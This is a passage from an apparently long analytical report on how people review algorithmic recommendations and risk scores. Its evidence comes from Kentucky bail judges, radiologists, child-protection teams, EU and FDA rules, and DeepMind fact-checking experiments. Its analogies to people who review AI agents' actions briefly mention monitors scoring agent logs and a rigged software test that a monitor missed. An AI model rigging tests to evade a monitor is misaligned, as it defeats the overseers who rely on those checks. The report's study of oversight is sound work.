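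| Trial | Display | Effect on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht, score alone | Risk of sickness as a percentage | 0.75 preventive measures per patient, against 0.66 | No clear difference: 41% sick, against 43% |
| Utrecht, with recommendation (not randomised) | Percentage and suggested treatment | 0.5 more drugs for patients at greater risk | Less sickness: odds ratio 0.60 |
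| REVEAL-HF | One-year risk of death and risk category | No change in drugs, devices or referrals | No difference: 38.9% died or returned to hospital, against 39.3% |
| PROMPT-HF (outpatients) | Missing drugs highlighted, with link to orders; no risk score | New class of drug for 25.7%, against 18.7% | No difference in admissions or emergency visits at 30 days |
| PROMPT-AHF (inpatients) | Personal drug recommendations, with link to orders; no risk score | More classes of drug for 34% in both groups | Main measure was prescribing |
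| Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial | The same prompt, interrupting or not | Recorded assessments in 22% of visits with interruption, 4% without | No recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group |
| CONCERN | Green, yellow or red icon, with reasons on request | About 25% more unplanned transfers to intensive care | Deaths 0.55%, against 0.95% |
| Taiwan electrocardiogram trial | Warning that the patient is at high risk | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Deaths 3.6%, against 4.3% |
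| Prediabetes study (not randomised) | Three-year risk and expected benefit of two treatments | 74% of high-risk patients treated, 8% of low-risk patients | Diabetes in 19.5%, against 27.6% |

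## Whether a recommendation informs people or protects them from blame

Anaesthetists and judges may follow recommendations for different reasons. In Utrecht, recommendations probably helped because doctors no longer had to turn a percentage into a treatment themselves. An anaesthetist rarely gets into trouble when a patient feels sick after surgery, but a judge may lose the next election after releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. For people whose mistakes become public, a recommendation can also protect them from some of the blame for a bad decision, because part of it falls on whoever wrote the recommendation.

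These explanations lead to different predictions about people who review AI outputs. If recommendations work by saving effort, they should influence any busy reviewer, especially in difficult cases. If they work by protecting reviewers from blame, they should influence those who are held personally responsible for mistakes, even in easy cases, and mostly towards decisions they could otherwise be blamed for. They should have less effect on reviewers whose decisions nobody traces, because those reviewers have little need for protection.

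### Bail decisions in Kentucky

The best evidence on whether recommendations protect people from blame comes from a change in Kentucky's bail law. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. A court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to be released. Albright calls release without money "lenient bail".

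The judge could also hear the defendant's risk level, which predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. The level came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?* For example, a new charge while another case is pending adds 7 points, and having no verified local address adds 2. Judges did not hear the total, only whether it meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24).

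A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug abuse and no other risk factors scores 13, which is moderate risk. A past felony conviction would add one point and make the same defendant high risk.

On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist and the risk bands stayed the same. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

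About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. It was responding to a growing prison and jail population, and the risk scores did not determine where it set the cut-off.

### What the timing and the cut-off show

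In June 2011, lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, up from 31%. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. This suggests that the recommendations made judges more lenient, rather than something else that changed at the same time.

High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, though, so Albright also compared cases just on either side of the cut-off. After the law changed, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more likely just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the cut-off, and those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. But those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap leaves 6.2 points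 for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who got lenient bail.

However, the court employee could leave the risk level out of the call before the law and had to include it afterwards. Some judges may therefore have changed their decisions because they were hearing the level for the first time.

To estimate how often judges heard the risk label before the law, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail at that boundary was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

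Let L be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Since judges newly heard the level in 20% of cases, the effect of the recommendation is

R = 6.2 − 0.2L.

The old gap of 6.5 points included 0.8L, so L was at most about 8.1. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80% figure, which is based on less than three months of pre-law data. If judges had been hearing the level in only half of cases, L could have been as high as 13 points, and the recommendation might have had no effect near the cut-off. The estimate has already come down once or twice. It was 50% in a March 2024 version and 40% in Albright's November 2024 version.

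The most convincing evidence comes from the cases of people charged with a misdemeanour who scored 0. Their low risk was obvious from the phone call, so judges can't have learned much from hearing the official risk level. Lenient bail still rose in these cases, from 66%, by about 15 percentage points.

### Is it blame?

Most judges already knew a defendant's risk level, so the recommendation should have changed little if it had only given them that information. Albright's explanation is that it changed how much blame judges would face for a mistake. Needless detention is hard to criticise, because nobody can tell that it was needless. When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature.

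The threshold formula, C/(C + M), shows how this could change a decision. C is the judge's loss from requiring money needlessly, and M is the judge's loss if a lenient decision goes wrong. With C = 1 and M = 3, the judge requires money when the risk is above 25%. If the recommendation halves M, the threshold rises to 40%. A defendant with a 30% risk is now released without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

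Albright also gives anecdotes of judges in New York saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Those calls came partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment. Officials who depart from a score or recommendation can evidently face more blame than if there had been none.

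The effort-saving explanation fits the Kentucky results less well. Defendants with a misdemeanour charge and a score of 0 were presumably among the easiest cases, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about as many percentage points for them as for everyone else.

Judges may have had other reasons to follow the recommendation. They may have thought the legislature had the right to decide, or found it a small nuisance to give a reason for an override. The recommendation may also have told them something about risk. "Moderate" doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so a judge who learned that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released might have concluded that they were less dangerous than the word suggested. But that would not explain the change for defendants who scored 0. Albright's current abstract is more cautious than the earlier ones. It refers to a change in "the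 cost of certain decisions" and no longer mentions liability or reputational cover.

Albright cites two other studies of official recommendations. Hausman (2024) found that American immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that sentencing guideline recommendations affected sentences even when arithmetic mistakes had made them too high or too low. Neither result shows whether judges and officials were trying to protect themselves from blame.

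The Kentucky study measured judges' decisions but not their outcomes, so it can't show whether the recommendation improved those decisions. The law, which ran to about 150 pages, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences. A harder problem in applying the result to AI is that the recommendation came from a state legislature, and a warning from a software company's model may protect a reviewer from blame much less.

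### The same recommendation, unevenly followed

Judges departed from the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. In the March 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that among defendants at low or moderate risk, lenient bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at almost the same rate before the law.

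Black defendants had slightly higher risk scores on average. If judges had followed every recommendation and required money from everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of this racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less. A 10-point higher share of Black defendants was associated with a response about 4 points smaller.

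Albright suggests that elected judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. This is a guess, and the link with the share of Black defendants lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for whether the county was rural. The 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis. Still, the Kentucky results show a source of disparity that didn't come up in the crisis hotline experiment, where the model itself was biased. Every Kentucky defendant with a given score got the same recommendation, and the disparity came from which judges followed it.

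The change may not have lasted. Megan Stevenson studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and, according to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), found that Kentucky judges' use of the risk assessment rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when officials' initial support waned.

The simplest version of the blame explanation doesn't easily account for that, since judges could have kept pointing to the law for as long as it was in force. Perhaps a recommendation protects people from blame only while those in charge visibly support it. Judges may also have just returned to their old habits. Either way, an average over the first two years could overstate the lasting effect.

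### What judges say about their scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Many judges doubted the scores but used them when it suited them.

Judges used the risk score partly to save effort. One said it was most useful when there was no time to read the file. But judges also talked openly about appearances. In one county, they had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might put them in it the next day. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted to citing the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do".

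In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say they were deciding "despite" it and give a brief moral assessment of the case. They risked criticism if they released someone against a high score and it went badly, but not if they detained someone against a low score.

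One of the hearings shows how hard it is to judge an override from outside. While a public defender was arguing for a client's release on the basis of a low score, the judge interrupted and ordered detention because the man had been carrying a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The risk tool didn't consider weapons, so the judge knew something relevant that the score left out and may well have been right. But detention was also less likely than release to draw newspaper coverage.

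The interviews suggest that a score without a recommendation can also protect people from blame, so removing the recommendation wouldn't necessarily make them take responsibility. The interviews can't show how much protection each display provides, because some of the judges also received recommendations. People may also misreport their own motives, although judges have little reason to invent unflattering ones.

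### How European and American rules treat the difference

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act treats scores and recommendations much alike. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, whether it is information or a recommendation. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems this year, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and migration control, so it may not cover someone who reviews a coding agent's actions.

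Making people aware that they over-rely on software is a sensible remedy if they haven't noticed it. It helps less when reviewers follow a recommendation because that is safest for them, since they may already know they are doing it.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final choice, in part so that someone is accountable for it. But if the choice turns out badly, a recruiter can blame the ranking only if they picked someone it ranked highly.

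American rules for medical software give more weight to the difference between informing and directing. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reproduces one of the conditions for exempting decision-support software from the device rules, which is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation.

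In 2022, the FDA said that risk scores fell outside the exemption, as specific treatment instructions did. In January 2026, it deleted that statement and said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The concession is also less secure than an exemption because, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain, the FDA still considers that software with a single output fails the legal test. The agency has only chosen not to regulate such software, and it could change its mind.

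Limits also apply to risk scores. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the leeway for scores that predict future heart trouble ends if the developer adds unvalidated inputs, and McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* also says the inputs must have established relevance. Whether the screen shows a number or an instruction now seems to matter less than what data the software uses, how urgent the prediction is, and whether the doctor has more than one reasonable option.

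A commentary in the National Law Review suggests that the FDA became more relaxed about single recommendations because the doctor must still review the recommendation and decide whether it suits the patient, and so still exercises independent judgement. The blame explanation casts doubt on this assumption. Even a doctor who has every opportunity to review a recommendation may see little reason to do so if following it is much easier to defend afterwards than departing from it.

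### What agreement is worth

A reviewer's agreement is not necessarily a second opinion, though companies and regulators may be tempted to count it as one. Suppose a system's recommendations are right 90% of the time. A careful reviewer who accepts all the correct ones and catches 80% of the wrong ones would still agree with the system 92% of the time, compared with 100% for a careless reviewer who accepts everything.

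| Out of 100 recommendations | Accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 92 | 2 |
| Careless reviewer | 100 | 10 |

If the company doesn't know whether the careful or the careless reviewer handled a case, there is a 50% chance that it was the careful one. Learning that the reviewer agreed with the recommendation lowers this only to 48%. But it matters which reviewer it was, because about 2% of the recommendations the careful one accepts are wrong, compared with 10% for the careless one.

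When following a recommendation protects reviewers from blame, they are more likely to agree with it carelessly. Checking takes time, and a reviewer who finds an apparent error has to either keep quiet, which is safe, or override the system and take the blame if it was right. A high rate of agreement in such a workplace is therefore weak evidence that reviewers checked the recommendations.

Overrides aren't always good evidence of careful review either. If a company punishes reviewers for letting harmful actions through but never for blocking harmless ones, a reviewer can block an action without looking at it closely, even when the system recommended allowing it. Allowing an action that the system recommended blocking is better evidence, because few people would take that risk without a reason.

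A company could measure how much its reviewers follow recommendations to avoid blame. In a random set of cases, it would still show reviewers the recommendation but leave it out of the permanent record, and tell them so beforehand. The recommendation would save just as much effort in those cases, but reviewers couldn't point to it later. If they followed it less often in those cases, they had been following it partly for protection.

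## Whether people with information the model lacks use it well

The best reason for a reviewer to depart from the model is a relevant fact that the model didn't use. By the formal argument, a reviewer with such a fact can do better than the action threshold, but only if they combine the fact correctly with the score. Sarbin's counsellors had interviews and personality tests that the clerk with the equation lacked, but they predicted grades no better. Newer studies of radiologists, judges and child protection workers suggest that having outside information is a poor predictor of who overrides the model well.

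### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether radiologists had information the model lacked. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities that certain conditions were present, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

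The AI used only the X-ray, so the patient's history was information it lacked. A radiologist without that history was in much the same position as someone reviewing a flagged log that the monitor has already scored.

A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, but cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough.

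Most of the radiologists (159) read 15 cases under each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 cases, each under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. The last two groups let the researchers compare the same doctor's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI.

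Radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each condition. The researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists, converted that average to a yes or no, and compared each radiologist's estimate with it. A radiologist who said 30% when the specialists' answer was no had an error of 0.30. The average error was 0.22.

Seeing the history reduced the error by 4%, or a little under 0.01. Seeing the AI's probabilities made no clear difference on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The probabilities had about the same effect whether or not the radiologists had the history.

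The outside information helped only a little. Even the 4% may overstate the benefit, because the five specialists had also read the history, so radiologists who saw it would tend to agree with them more, even where it was misleading. But some of the treating doctors' notes contained no clinical information, and a fuller history might have helped more.

### How the radiologists weighed the AI against their own reading

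When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's. To find out why this didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading.

Let O be the odds of disease according to the radiologist's own reading. Let R be the factor by which the AI's output should multiply those odds. The researchers assumed that the radiologist's final odds are

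R^b × O^d.

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own opinion (d). The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own opinion.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of disease, or odds of 3 to 7. The AI then gives an output that is four times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If this output is entirely new evidence, the odds should rise to 12 to 7, or 63%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 40%.

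Underweighting good evidence wastes some of it but shouldn't make anyone's judgments worse. The radiologists' judgments did get worse in many cases, and the researchers attribute this to radiologists treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts one patient's risk at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. The AI's figure is above the 10% base rate, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence of disease will raise the estimate, to about 67% with the estimated weights. But if, among patients this radiologist puts at 60%, an AI score of 30% is more common in healthy patients than in sick ones, the radiologist should lower the estimate.

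Treating the AI as independent evidence would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and seeing the AI raised the error in those readings by 0.042. In another 25%, treating it as independent would push the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, the push would be in the right direction but too strong, and the error rose by 0.032. These changes nearly cancel out across all readings, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference.

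Kappen and colleagues warned about this mistake in Utrecht, where an anaesthetist might count a patient's carsickness twice, once in the model's score and once in their own judgement. Doctors can make it even when they have information the model lacks, because their opinions mix that information with facts the model has already used. Agarwal and colleagues had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output, but that evidently wasn't enough to help them separate the two kinds of information.

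An ideal combination of the AI's output and the radiologists' own readings would have been more accurate than either alone. Given how the radiologists actually behaved, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's output. For cloudy patches on the lung, they would involve a radiologist in at most 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. This still uses the radiologists' information, but they usually don't have to combine it with a score.

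The experiment was short and the AI dates from 2019, so more practice or a better model could change these results. Results also varied widely among radiologists, and 48% did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. Experience did not reliably predict who would gain.

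### Comparing judges with the algorithm

In their ordinary work, bail judges have information that the algorithm lacks, and nobody controls what they see. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested for a new crime, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

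The judges had some information the model lacked, mostly from the same report that showed the scores. The report described the charges and stated whether the defendant was homeless, had a telephone number or lived in another state. A court officer could add a warning, for example that the defendant was a threat to a witness. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

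Judges' overrides were hard to evaluate. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones too, so a high rate of misconduct among the people released might reflect leniency rather than poor judgement. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. If a judge released 80 out of 100 people, the comparison was with the 80 who had the lowest scores.

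But the judge had detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers got around this by using how the court assigned cases. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges effectively at random, so different judges saw similar people.

Among defendants below a given risk score, one judge might release 85%, another 92% and another 98%. Plotting the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against the judge's release rate, then extending a fitted line to 100%, estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had gone free. Repeating this at different scores gives the algorithm's misconduct rate for each possible release rate.

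The method depends on the line remaining accurate beyond the most lenient judge. This assumption is less risky because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the results were similar.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but that figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The version published in 2025 reports the same split between the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm and the rest.

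Judges are supposed to detain the most dangerous defendants, but they can do worse than chance at identifying them. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and about 132 of those missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 such cases. The 170 people whom judges detained would therefore have added only 15, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among the people released. The 9% is a rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%, but even 20% would be only about 4 percentage points higher than the rate among the people released.

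### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably, and the true share could be close to zero. Judges do seem to differ in skill, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues compared high-skill judges with the rest, generously counting a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and responded similarly to facts it had already used, such as earlier arrests.

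High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used the other facts. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people the court officer had added a warning about, although both indicated higher risk. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

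The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. If judges had followed these predictions, the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse. Some of that gap arose because the researchers had sorted judges by their results. But the sorting didn't guarantee that the predicted decisions would lead to similar misconduct rates, so their similarity suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

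Low-skill judges reacted partly to things unrelated to the defendant. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release other, unrelated defendants, while high-skill judges did not change. The fear of blame that Albright suspects in Kentucky could cause the same reaction, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the judges had misjudged the risk. But fear of headlines about violent crime can't easily explain the main result, which was similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes.

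A judge's years of experience, law degree or past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be high-skill, but the study tested so many characteristics that this one link could be due to chance.

Judges are not unusually bad at using information the model lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse employees. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

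### Child protection workers who heard the call

In child protection, a risk score seems to have helped people use information the model lacked. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about six workers discussed the new reports and decided which families to investigate, but they could investigate only about 30%.

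For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score in the household shown most prominently. The score predicted whether the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. It was based on records, mostly of the family's earlier contact with child protection. The display showed only the scores, and workers did not have to use them. Workers mentioned the score in their notes for at least 73% of discussions.

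The screen also showed the probability behind each score, such as 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Workers seem to have discussed only the score, which is consistent with how the Utrecht anaesthetists behaved.

The model did not use the new report, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Managers had trained workers on what this omission meant. State law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history may score 20, but that doesn't justify a visit if the caller describes nothing that the law treats as abuse or neglect.

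Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, but the children in their group had fewer hospital visits for injuries. The group without the score averaged 0.21 visits per child, and the group with it averaged 0.06 fewer (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.11), a 29% reduction. An index combining injuries with four other signs of possible harm also improved.

The result for injuries is encouraging but uncertain. Among the index's five parts, only injuries showed a clear change, and visits that hospitals recorded as maltreatment were too rare to show whether they had changed. After registering their plan, Grimon and Mills also decided to limit their analysis of hospital visits to children reported in the trial's first year. This was reasonable because it left enough time for harm to appear, and the main results held when they included all the children.

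With the score, workers chose to investigate children at greater risk of harm, but they didn't investigate more of the children with high scores, so they were not simply following it. Their notes show that they paid more attention to what was new in the call, to all the children in the family and to who had custody. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score had less need to search through old records and could think about the current allegation in light of the family's history.

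The trial had no group in which the score alone decided. Grimon and Mills estimate that even a best-case rule using only the score would have protected children no better than the workers did, though the estimate is imprecise. Workers with the score also picked out children with high scores who later came to little harm, which is the kind of override that supporters of discretion hope for.

A similar tool had less effect in another study. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared teams in a large county in the western United States where, because of a software quirk, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. Across about 130,000 observations, morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports but treated high-risk reports no differently, and the effect faded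 over time. The study measured workers' decisions, not injuries, so it doesn't contradict the Colorado trial. It does suggest that seeing a score alongside a new allegation may not change a team's habits for long.

### Catching a score that is wrong

Outside information can also help people notice when a score is wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in child protection since 2016, and its software calculated some of the scores incorrectly. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) showing that hotline workers were more likely to override those scores than correct ones. They add that the study could not measure how much this improved decisions.

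Reviewers can sometimes catch such errors without outside information, but only when the errors are gross. A worker who has read a family's long record may notice that a low score doesn't fit it, just as a good programmer could spot the rigged software test that the monitor missed.

Workers may also know that a model predicts the wrong thing. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), Allegheny County's Department of Human Services explains that the county's first tool predicted both removal from home and whether someone would report the child again. Later versions dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. A worker who overrides such a score may agree with the prediction and still be right about the child.

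### People who have only the file

If outside information is what makes overrides good, people without it should make worse ones. Green and Chen (2019) ran online experiments in which laypeople judged defendants from a case file, with and without a risk score. Grimon and Mills cite these experiments, and one by Skeem and colleagues (2020), as finding worrying differences in overrides by race and income. But Kentucky's judges, who had legal authority, local knowledge and a phone call about each defendant, also followed recommendations unevenly by race. People in online experiments also have little at stake, so their mistakes can't all be attributed to a lack of information.

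The radiologist study is a fairer test, because the same people worked with and without the patient's history. The history made them slightly more accurate, but it didn't increase how much the AI helped them. Neither the bail study nor the Colorado trial varied outside information. The judges always had the report and the social workers always heard the call, so those studies can show how well people used such information but not how much having it helped.

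### Why the social workers did better than the judges

The kind of information probably explains some of the difference. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, which the model didn't, and the law required them to consider it. The allegation was also largely separate from the family's history, so the teams had less risk of counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists, by contrast, had to combine the AI's reading of an image with their own reading of the same image. The judges had a page of details, only some of them useful, and little to help them identify the useful ones.

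The social workers had also helped to design the tool, knew what it left out and had to agree on each decision as a team, while judges decided alone. Any of these advantages could matter more than the information did. The two studies also measured different things, since the trial compared people with and without a score, while the bail study compared people's decisions with the algorithm's.

Access to outside information is therefore only a weak predictor of better overrides. It is a stronger predictor when the information bears directly on the decision and the person knows the model hasn't used it. A flag reviewer who asks the user whether they wanted a folder deleted gets this kind of information. A reviewer who blocks the deletion because the agent's log looks odd, or because another agent caused a disaster last week, is more like the judge who worries about an out-of-state address.

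## How the display changes accuracy when people check AI outputs

Most of the evidence so far comes from people making decisions about patients, defendants and families. The closest equivalent to the Utrecht studies for people who check AI-written text is a series of experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online whether sentences from an AI system were accurate. They varied how much these raters saw of a second AI system's attempt to check the same sentences.

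### The fact-checking task

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper's example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's rating as correct.

The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for each one. It quotes the most relevant passages, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and kept the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%. The confidence scores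 were fairly well calibrated.

The AI's verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. People working without the AI were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people's majority vote was right for 71.3%. People and the AI made different errors, although both were given the same sentences and could search the same web.

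Accepting the AI's confident verdicts and sending the other 280 sentences to people gave an accuracy of 89.3%, slightly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the accuracy a little.

A company that divides the work this way will give people the cases that are hardest for the AI, so Jain and colleagues tested their displays on those cases.

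### Nine displays and one improvement

Ten separate groups of raters took part. One worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work:

- One group saw only the search results.
- One saw the search results and the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence.
- Six saw various combinations of three parts: the evidence with the AI's reasoning, the verdict, and the confidence figure.
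- One saw a "debate", in which one write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't.

On the 280 hard sentences, unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time, the only statistically significant improvement (P = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone, and slightly but not significantly higher with the six combinations than with no help. It was lower with the debate (64.9%) than with no help, perhaps because the debate put twice as much text on the screen as the next longest display.

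The improvement from showing evidence may be a false positive. If none of the nine displays made any difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one P value this low.

The pattern is more informative when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict was right. In the table, figures marked "about" are converted from the odds ratios and overall accuracy that Jain and colleagues report.

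| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | about 79% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 88% | about 43% | 69.8% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 77% | about 53% | about 67% |

Showing raters the AI's evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Quotations offered in support of a wrong verdict can still help a rater reach the right answer. Showing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped more than showing evidence when the verdict was right, but it misled raters badly when the verdict was wrong, as critics of recommendations would expect.

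Telling people about the AI's uncertainty did not prevent this. Every display carried warnings that the information could be misleading. Some also showed a confidence figure, which for these sentences indicated that the verdict was wrong about four times in ten. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together were still right only about 46% of the time when the AI was wrong.

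The researchers offered some groups double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With this bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI had misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were misled as much with the bonus as without it. These raters faced no newspaper coverage or angry voters, so people can follow wrong verdicts even when they have no fear of blame.

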